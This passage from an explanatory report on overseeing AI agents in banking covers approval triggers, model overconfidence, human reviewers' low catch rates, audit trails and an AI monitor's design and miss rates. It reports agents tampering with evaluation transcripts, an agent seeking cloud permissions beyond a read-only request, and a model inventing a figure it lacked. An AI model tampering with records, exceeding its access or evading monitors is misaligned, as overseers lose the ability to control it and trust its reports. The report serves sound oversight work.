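Firms can combine triggers so that any one of them stops the agent. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This is safer than averaging the factors into one score, which would let high confidence outweigh a large irreversible payment. But each added trigger adds reviews, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting a trigger's rate into the number of cases people will receive. A trigger that fires on 5% of the refund agent's disputes produces about 500 reviews a month, or 16 or 17 a day.

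When a trigger fires, the software has to hold the action until somebody answers. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system suspends the agent, records the pending decision, notifies the approver and resumes only after a response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that each request should name the person responsible for the decision and give the evidence, the available options and the reason the software can't decide. The bank also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, because if refunds go out automatically after two days, one could go out just because the clerk was too busy to review it.

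### Can an agent tell when it is wrong?

Requiring approval when an agent reports low confidence could catch difficult cases that look ordinary by every other measure, but only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers often group cases by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect.

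For confidence to be useful as a trigger, the agent must be calibrated and must also report higher confidence on cases it gets right than on cases it gets wrong, which is called discrimination. An agent that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence on every dispute is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the bank choose which disputes to check. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 if the scores carry no information.

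Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both qualities lacking. They gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same model, in a separate run, inspect the finished work and estimate its chance of being correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
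| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work began seemed slightly better at separating successes from failures, although the differences were too small to be certain. Finished work may look plausible enough to hide how difficult the task was. The GPT and Claude models usually became less confident partway through a task, but their confidence fell about as much when they went on to complete the task as when they failed.

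Newer models have replaced all three, and these tasks were much harder than routine refunds. Still, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reached a similar conclusion and found that every model tested was overconfident. Most models could separate likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. The models' choices about which tasks to attempt were roughly sensible given their own estimates of success, so their poor decisions came from overconfident estimates.

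DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found another problem, which is that models differ widely in how confident they must be before acting without a person. They tested eight models on tasks that included predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or passed it to a person. In most conditions, the prompt told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. GPT-5-mini's threshold for acting was an accuracy of only about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was about 91%. Two other models tended to ask for help even when accuracy was close to 100%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

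A bank that checked only averages would also have missed large errors in GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy. Those estimates averaged 80%, close to the true figure of 78%. But the model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of online comments.

More recent models still give wrong answers with high confidence. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Luna 1,000 legal questions and asked it to pick the right holding for each from a list. When they removed the correct holding, the model still chose a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

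The results on guessing vary more from model to model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as business and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

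These rates leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so they are not error rates. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas the refund agent can look up the payment record. But the gap between 4% and 51% suggests that some models are much more likely than others to stop when they lack a fact. Scoring may encourage guessing, because a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A bank that judges its agent only by how many disputes it closes would create the same incentive.

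When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failed tasks it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For the GPT model, however, the instruction lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work. A statistical correction was better at lowering confidence across the board, but it left the order of the cases unchanged, so it couldn't help the bank choose which ones to review.

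DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking for help, and let them reason at greater length. GPT-5-mini then made the lower-cost choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. Further training raised a small Qwen model's score to almost 100% on a test that supplied the accuracy figure it needed. When the figure was missing, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the cost rule, which is easier than recognising its own mistakes.

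In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on the outcomes of its own attempts at simulated tasks, reducing its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it tended to fail. The agent still had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent trained this way might learn that disputes with blurred delivery photographs are risky, but still not know which photographs it has misread.

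A bank can therefore use stated confidence to add reviews, but shouldn't let high confidence cancel a review that another trigger requires. It should set the confidence threshold using past disputes with known answers, and set it again whenever the model changes. In the legal pilot, a 90% threshold greatly reduced wrong choices, but *Commit or Abstain?* notes that finding such a threshold requires cases with known answers.

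### Separating the initiator from the approver

Long before AI, banks divided risky transactions between two employees, a practice called segregation of duties. The maker enters the transaction and the checker authorises it. Khuperkar's *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments* describes this as a decades-old principle in Indian banking and proposes making the agent the maker and a named person the checker. The agent could not directly change the bank's core systems. Khuperkar, who founded a company that sells AI systems, offers no test of the arrangement, but its main advantage is clear: the bank can stop the agent's payments at once by withholding approval, without retraining the model or rewriting software.

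The separation can fail when an employee directs the agent. If a clerk tells an agent to prepare a supplier's payment and then approves it, the system's records list the agent as maker and the clerk as checker, but the clerk has controlled both steps. The payment software should therefore record who instructed the agent and block that person from approving the payment.

Using another agent as the checker would be cheaper, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* allows a more authorised agent to approve an action. Evidence from programming tasks gives reason for caution, especially if both agents use the same model. Kaddour and colleagues found that the GPT model rated its own work 23 percentage points higher than other models' work. The models were also overconfident about one another's work, so using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. A second agent can still help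 by looking for faults and sending doubtful cases to a person. If it can also approve payments, the bank should measure what share of faults it catches, as it would for a clerk.

### Graduated oversight of AI-written code

Software development agents need a different kind of approval, because one change to a program can affect every customer. If an agent rewrites the rule that decides which refunds go to a clerk, a mistake could alter thousands of decisions without making any single payment look unusual. That change needs close review, but reviewing every change as closely would waste much of the time the agent saves.

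Kang, who works at the technology company DoiT International, proposes three tiers of oversight for AI-written code in regulated firms. Software assigns each task to a tier based on whether the code affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

| Tier | Example | What a person does |
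|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving credit | Approves the plan before the agent writes the code, and the finished code before release |
| 2 | Updating the transfer screen in a mobile app | Approves the finished code before release |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Watches for problems after automatic release |

The agent that wrote the code can never approve its release. Kang calls the second tier "human-over-the-loop", but a person still approves each change before it takes effect, so it is a form of human-in-the-loop oversight.

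A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive releases without an anomaly, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance staff agree. An anomaly, a security incident or a change in regulation moves it back up immediately. After 20 releases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15% by a common rule of thumb, so the compliance staff's judgement matters more than the count.

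The scheme is meant to assign code to the stricter tier when the classification is uncertain, but the order of its published rules partly prevents this. The software assigns customer-facing code to tier 2 before it checks whether the classification is uncertain or whether the code feeds into a function such as credit approval. A customer-facing program that feeds directly into credit approval therefore goes to tier 2, even though an internal program with the same connection goes to the stricter tier 1. A firm could correct this by running those two checks first.

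Nobody has yet reported a test of the scheme in a working firm. Kang estimates that it would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned AI coding, compared with 45% to 65% if every change went through tier 1. These figures come from assumptions about how many tasks fall into each tier and how much each tier slows the work. For the central estimate of 91%, Kang assumes that 70% of tasks are in tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed. A bank whose code mostly serves customers or approves credit would have fewer tasks in that tier and save less time.

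## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but sometimes far fewer than the 70% assumed for the refund clerks. In two 2026 experiments, people approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. They stopped about 14% of the actions they should have refused in one experiment and about 60% in the other. The tasks differed from refund work, so a bank has to measure its own clerks' catch rate.

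Even if the clerks do catch 70% of errors and review every dispute, some cases stay wrong:

share of cases still wrong = error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 1% × (1 − 0.70) = 0.3%

To reach 0.1% through review alone, the clerks would have to catch 90% of errors.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for failures. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) explains that the person loses practice at the job and a sense of what the system is doing, because the system usually runs smoothly. A clerk who has spent two years approving the agent's refunds may be worse at judging a difficult dispute than a clerk who still settles disputes by hand.

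Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described how people misuse automation by relying on it too much and disuse it by ignoring it when it would help. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that agents make this problem worse because they act as well as recommend.

Automation bias is relying too much on automated output. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without the aid.

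Attention also fades when problems are rare. Around 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements, and their detection rate fell sharply within half an hour. If an agent decides 1% of refund disputes wrongly, a clerk who reviews 50 a day sees a wrong decision about once every two days, and even less often with a better agent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI.

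Time pressure makes approval the easy choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens also make refusing harder than approving. For example, a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to write an explanation to refuse it. Caseloads may also grow faster than staff. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* gives the example of a team that goes from 50 decisions a day to 500.

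The same article points out that credit analysts learn judgement by doing junior work, which firms often automate first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also argues that long use of automated systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. The article is an opinion piece and the paper is a position paper, so neither shows how quickly a bank's reviewers would lose their skill.

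Finally, the reviewer may see only the evidence the agent selected. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong parcel and refuses a claim because that parcel is marked "delivered". The courier record is genuine and the refusal follows from it, so a careful clerk could find nothing wrong with the file unless they checked the tracking number against the order. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and validation used to justify its action. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only 4 clearly showed independent validation. Firms may have controls they don't describe publicly.

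### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

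Anthropic used this result to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs. A trained clerk who is accountable for the refunds might do much better.

Yan (2026) found a higher catch rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

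Some of the actions that reviewers let through may not have been mistakes. Of those 34 participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Excluding the phone call, the group's catch rate would be about 68%.

Much of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from how easy the actions were to read and how many of them were bad. Yan's participants read short descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Anthropic's testers read technical commands and saw only one planted dangerous command per session. Refund disputes are easier to read than computer commands, but wrong decisions among them are about as rare as dangerous commands were in Anthropic's test.

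Reviewing an agent's finished work is also difficult. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

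In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants recognized only 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw those steps as a flowchart, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. In the third study, a new display based on that list helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

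Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in stages from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. The AI was always wrong by the end, so the physicians must have rejected its answer at least 58% of the time at that stage. But only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. This was a laboratory task, and 38% of the physicians were still in training, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't rely on clerks to notice when a supplier's update has damaged the refund agent.

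There is less evidence from finance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, but they largely ignored the AI's advice, according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's account of the study. The closest evidence on financial paperwork is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on debt cases that a lender can win because the borrower doesn't respond. Reviewers with AI help tended to accept its incorrect recommendations, but the effect was small.

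People often overrule AI in some settings. According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one trial followed a risk-scoring system's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies also report frequent overrides. But overrides help only if reviewers make them in the right cases. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments predate today's agents, but they show that adding a person doesn't automatically improve a decision.

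The table applies several catch rates to the refund agent's 100 errors a month. The experimental rates come from other kinds of work, so the table shows how much the catch rate matters but doesn't predict a bank's results.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Errors missed | Disputes still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 95 | 0.95% |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 86 | 0.86% |
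| 59.6% | Yan's participants who approved every action | 40 | 0.40% |
| 70% | Assumption for the refund clerks | 30 | 0.30% |
| 90% | Hypothetical target | 10 | 0.10% |

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect clerk would approve 99% of its decisions.

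Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission requests tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

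Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. The agents received updates during the study, and better code could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell. Two other findings support the habit explanation. Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date once experience was taken into account, a result that *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) repeats. Approval of code written by people in the same projects didn't rise.

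As users gain experience, some also seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which is human-on-the-loop oversight. In an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, as summarised by the third-party site jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, but the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

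### Can human approval make a flawed system look safe?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require, so requiring a person's approval gives little protection. Green also argued that the requirement can do harm, because an organisation can justify a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, which discusses Green's work, adds that the organisation can then blame whoever clicked "approve".

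At the bank, a manager might accept an agent with a 5% error rate because a clerk reviews every refund. If nobody has measured how many errors the clerk catches, the manager has no evidence that the review makes the agent acceptable. Green would require the organisation to show that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before it uses the system.

One reply is that many experiments test reviewers under poor conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. The survey suggests a lack of incentive to check the AI explains much of the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that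 participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public.

On this view, human oversight can work if reviewers have enough time, the authority to refuse, evidence that doesn't come only from the agent, and a reason to object. For a refund clerk, that would mean a few minutes per case, the power to stop a refund without a manager's permission, direct access to the courier's records, and no target for cases closed per hour. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says no reviewer will raise an alarm unless they can do so without penalty.

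This reply is plausible, but it rests mostly on comparisons between studies rather than on experiments that gave reviewers all four conditions. Even if it is right, much of Green's point holds, because a policy that merely requires a person's approval guarantees none of the four. A bank that wants to rely on its clerks should therefore be able to state their catch rate. A technology executive similarly argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should check whether each human review reduces the risk it is meant to reduce. The executive adds that a review that rarely changes anything may still be worth keeping for accountability.

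### How can a bank measure and raise the catch rate?

#### Planted errors

The bank can't work out its catch rate from ordinary reviews, because it doesn't know how many errors the clerks missed. It can measure the rate by planting wrong decisions among the real ones and counting how many the clerks reject. The payment system must block any planted refund that a clerk approves. Anthropic's experiment used this method and changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing.

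A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the clerks catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. An obvious error, such as a £6,000 refund for a £60 pair of shoes, would make the clerks look better at catching mistakes than they are.

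Planting errors might also keep clerks alert, since 200 planted errors a month would triple the number they see. Business Today recommends planted errors for training reviewers but does not test whether they help. Planted errors could also make clerks too suspicious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias can lead people to give AI output too little weight, so the bank should also count how many correct decisions the clerks overturn.

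#### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another clerk decides the dispute without seeing the agent's decision or the first clerk's. If each clerk independently catches 70% of errors, both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). Together they would catch 91 of the month's 100 errors, if someone settles their disagreements correctly.

But clerks who work from the same file won't be fully independent. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors come from a record that neither clerk can tell is misleading, and each clerk independently catches 70 of the other 80. Together they would catch only about 79. Giving the second clerk direct access to the courier's system might help more than adding a third clerk.

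The bank can also estimate the catch rate without planting errors, by checking how many of the second clerk's finds the first clerk also made. If the clerks are independent, the first will have found about 49 of the second's 70, or 70%. With the 20 unrecognisable errors, the overlap rises to about 61 of 70, so the bank would estimate a catch rate of 87% when the true rate is still 70%. Planting errors that include misleading records would reveal the overestimate.

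Experiments give only limited support for hiding the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading answers helped people on hard questions that the model got right, but not on those it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern, but they were only about as accurate as people working alone.

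Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time in the final stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A second clerk who never sees the agent's decision can't defer to it, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement directly.

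#### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that sending people fewer requests would help, and approval triggers are one way to do that. It may also help to ask people about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. But some users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake.

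Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests don't necessarily mean better decisions. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that was asked to approve every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

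An AI model selected ten actions for another group to review, including all seven excessive ones. Participants in that group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 actions. The simulated day was probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so selecting actions this way might still help clerks who review cases all day. But the results suggest that reviewers still need to be able to tell what is wrong with an action, even when the right ones are selected for them.

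#### Approval patterns

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates change and checking long runs of approvals by one person. They haven't tested these measures. Long runs are also common among careful clerks, because most of the agent's decisions are right. With a 1% error rate and a 70% catch rate, a clerk rejects about 0.7% of cases (ignoring correct decisions rejected by mistake). The chance of approving n cases in a row is then

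0.993^n

This is about 50% for 100 cases and 3% for 500. We can therefore infer little from a run of 100 approvals, but a run of 500 is a good reason to recheck some of the clerk's files.

Written comments are harder to use as a warning sign. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* notes that the code reviewers' comments had a median length of 11 words and that reviewers concentrated on different things, so it is hard to judge effort from simple measures of wording. The bank could instead log whether a clerk opened the courier's record before approving a decision that depended on it. A clerk who never opens the record can't be checking the delivery, though opening it doesn't prove that the clerk read it carefully.

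## How is a running agent monitored and stopped?

Clerks miss some of an agent's mistakes and never see most of its decisions, because only some decisions trigger an approval. A bank therefore has to monitor the agent while it runs by recording what it does, setting alerts, tracking its error rate and rechecking some finished cases. Some faults set off an alert within seconds, but a moderate rise in wrong decisions can take days to notice. Stopping the agent may take only a moment, but staff still have to sort out the disputes it leaves half-finished.

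### What the audit trail has to record

For the £60 refund for the missing shoes, the audit trail would contain the following:

| Record | Entry for this dispute | What the bank can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer's claim that the shoes never arrived | Whether the agent worked on the right problem |
| The data read | The payment record, and a copy of the courier's page as it stood that day | Whether the agent had the right facts |
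| Each tool call | The message to the shop and the £60 credit, with times and replies | Whether the agent did anything extra |
| The model version | The model, prompt and refund rules in use | Which other cases the same fault could affect |
| Approvals | None needed, or the clerk's name and what the clerk saw | Who was responsible |
| The result | The credit on the account and the letter to the customer | Whether the outcome matches the agent's summary |

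The bank needs its own copy of the courier's page because the courier may correct the page later. The model version is especially useful after a fault. If a supplier's update on Tuesday made the agent misread tracking numbers, the bank can review only the disputes the new version settled.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends keeping an audit trail of every transaction made by agents that move money, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Some firms keep poor records even for simpler systems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation at firms without a structured way of testing and approving AI.

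#### Protecting the record

The agent and its helper agents must be unable to edit the record. The engineers who maintain the agent and the clerks who approve its decisions must also be unable to edit it, because investigators may later use it to judge their work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

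The simplest protection is to have other systems write the record. The payment system logs each credit, the customer database logs each file the agent opens, and both send their entries to a separate store that the agent's login can't access.

Software can also make tampering visible by calculating a short fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

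H is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes unpredictably if even one character of the input changes. Changing Monday's entry would therefore change every later fingerprint. An administrator with full control of the store could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly send the latest fingerprint to another department or an outside firm for safekeeping.

Fingerprints can't show that an entry was false or missing from the start. To check for that, the bank has to compare the record with its ledger, which should show the same refunds for the same amounts.

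#### Finding an agent that reads too much

The log can also show when an agent reads more customer data than its task needs. The dispute over the shoes involves only one customer. If the log includes the customer number for every record the agent opens, software can compare it with the number on the dispute and raise an alert when they differ. The software couldn't make this comparison if the log contained only the words "opened account".

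An agent that reads too much of the right customer's file is harder to spot. If it normally opens six records per dispute, a dispute where it opens 60 stands out. But if it reads two years of card payments in every dispute, no case looks unusual, and the bank will notice only if it compares the log with a list of what the job requires. The same comparison shows which permissions the agent never uses, so the bank can withdraw them.

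### Alerts, error tracking and random inspection

Alerts on fixed conditions work fastest. The bank lists events that should be rare or impossible, and software notifies a named person as soon as one occurs. For the refund agent, the list might include a credit with no matching dispute, more than 30 refunds in an hour, or ten failed attempts in a row to reach the courier's system.

An alert is useful only if somebody has the authority and duty to act on it, as Knight Capital's unread emails showed. The FCA found that some UK firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. National Law Review reports that these firms had no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged.

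Fixed conditions can't catch a fault that nobody anticipated, or a wrong decision that looks like a right one.

#### Tracking results over time

The bank can look for those faults in the agent's results. It won't know the true error rate straight away, because customers may take weeks to appeal and those who wrongly receive money rarely complain. But it can follow figures that change sooner, such as the share of claims the agent refuses, the average refund and the share of cases that go to a clerk.

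Suppose the agent normally refuses 20% of claims, or about 66 of the 330 it handles each day. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of

√(330 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 7.3

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a figure moves more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means fewer than about 44 refusals or more than 88 in a day. Ten extra wrong refusals a day would usually go unnoticed, because 76 is well inside that range. Over a week, though, the agent would refuse about 532 claims instead of 462, which is above the weekly limit of about 520. Chance variation partly cancels out over longer periods, so weekly totals can reveal small, lasting changes that don't show up in daily totals, but the warning comes later.

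This calculation assumes that the disputes don't change. Couriers may lose more parcels after Christmas, for example, in which case the agent should refuse fewer claims. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar problem in monitoring the company's agents, since changes in users, tasks and settings make models hard to compare. One of OpenAI's solutions is to run different models on the same past conversations, with another language model simulating the replies from software tools.

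Every night, a bank could similarly rerun 500 old disputes with known answers. If the error rate rose from 1% to 4%, wrong answers would rise from about five to about 20. The test could catch a bad update from the model's supplier within a day. It would miss a new kind of fraud, because the old disputes don't contain it.

#### Random inspection

Random inspection doesn't require the bank to guess what might go wrong. A clerk takes finished cases at random and checks the agent's decisions. If e is the agent's error rate, s the share of cases that clerks inspect and d their catch rate, the average number of cases up to the first error they find is

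1 ÷ (e × s × d)

Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from 1% to 4%, clerks inspect 5% of cases and they catch 70% of the errors they see. The average is then

1 ÷ (0.04 × 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 714 cases

At 330 cases a day, this takes about two days. By then the agent has made about 29 mistakes. Inspecting more cases shortens the wait but costs more:

| Share inspected | Monthly cost at £4 a case | Cases up to the first catch | Time | Wrong outcomes by then |
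|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £400 | 3,571 | 11 days | 143 |
| 5% | £2,000 | 714 | 2 days | 29 |
| 10% | £4,000 | 357 | 1 day | 14 |
| 20% | £8,000 | 179 | Half a day | 7 |

The last column doesn't depend on the error rate. With 5% inspection, the bank finds its first error after the agent has made about 29 mistakes on average, whether that takes a day or a month. The bank therefore finds a sudden, severe fault sooner. If an update made the agent mishandle 90 of 330 disputes a day, clerks would find an error after the agent had handled about 105 cases on average, or roughly eight hours.

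These are averages, and the wait can be much longer. With a 4% error rate, there is a one-in-20 chance that the agent will settle about 2,140 cases, more than six days' work, before a clerk catches an error. The wait is also longer if clerks don't inspect cases as soon as the agent closes them. If they are a week behind, the average wait rises from two days to nine.

Clerks would find an error about every nine days even at the usual 1% error rate, so finding one doesn't prove that the rate has risen. The bank has to count errors to tell a real rise from bad luck. When clerks inspect 5% of cases, they check about 117 a week. Suppose the bank raises an alarm whenever they find three or more errors in a week. At the usual error rate, it would raise a false alarm about one week in 20. If the error rate rose to 4%, it would raise the alarm in the first week a little less than two-thirds of the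 time, and within two weeks about 87% of the time.

The bank can improve its chances of catching errors by reserving some inspections for particular kinds of case. If the agent starts getting every partial refund wrong, a purely random sample of 17 cases a day will include fewer than one partial refund on average. If the bank reserves four of the 17 for partial refunds, clerks should catch about three errors on the first day.

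### Using another AI model as the monitor

People can't read every step that an agent takes. The Financial Stability Board's draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, and that another AI agent may have to help with monitoring. The Asian Banker relays the draft's example of a bank whose fraud agent draws on systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The bank's fraud team can't review that many signals, but it approves each new fraud detection rule that the agent proposes.

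Claude Code's automatic check is a well-documented example of an AI monitor. It uses a language model to examine riskier actions before they take effect, and it blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands that most human testers approved. According to Anthropic, the check has two stages. First, a quick filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision.

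The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. As a result, the agent's explanations can't influence what the monitor approves, and instructions hidden in a document can't reach the monitor. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The monitor stopped the agent because the action didn't match the request.

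Anthropic measured the monitor's errors on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The sample has only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

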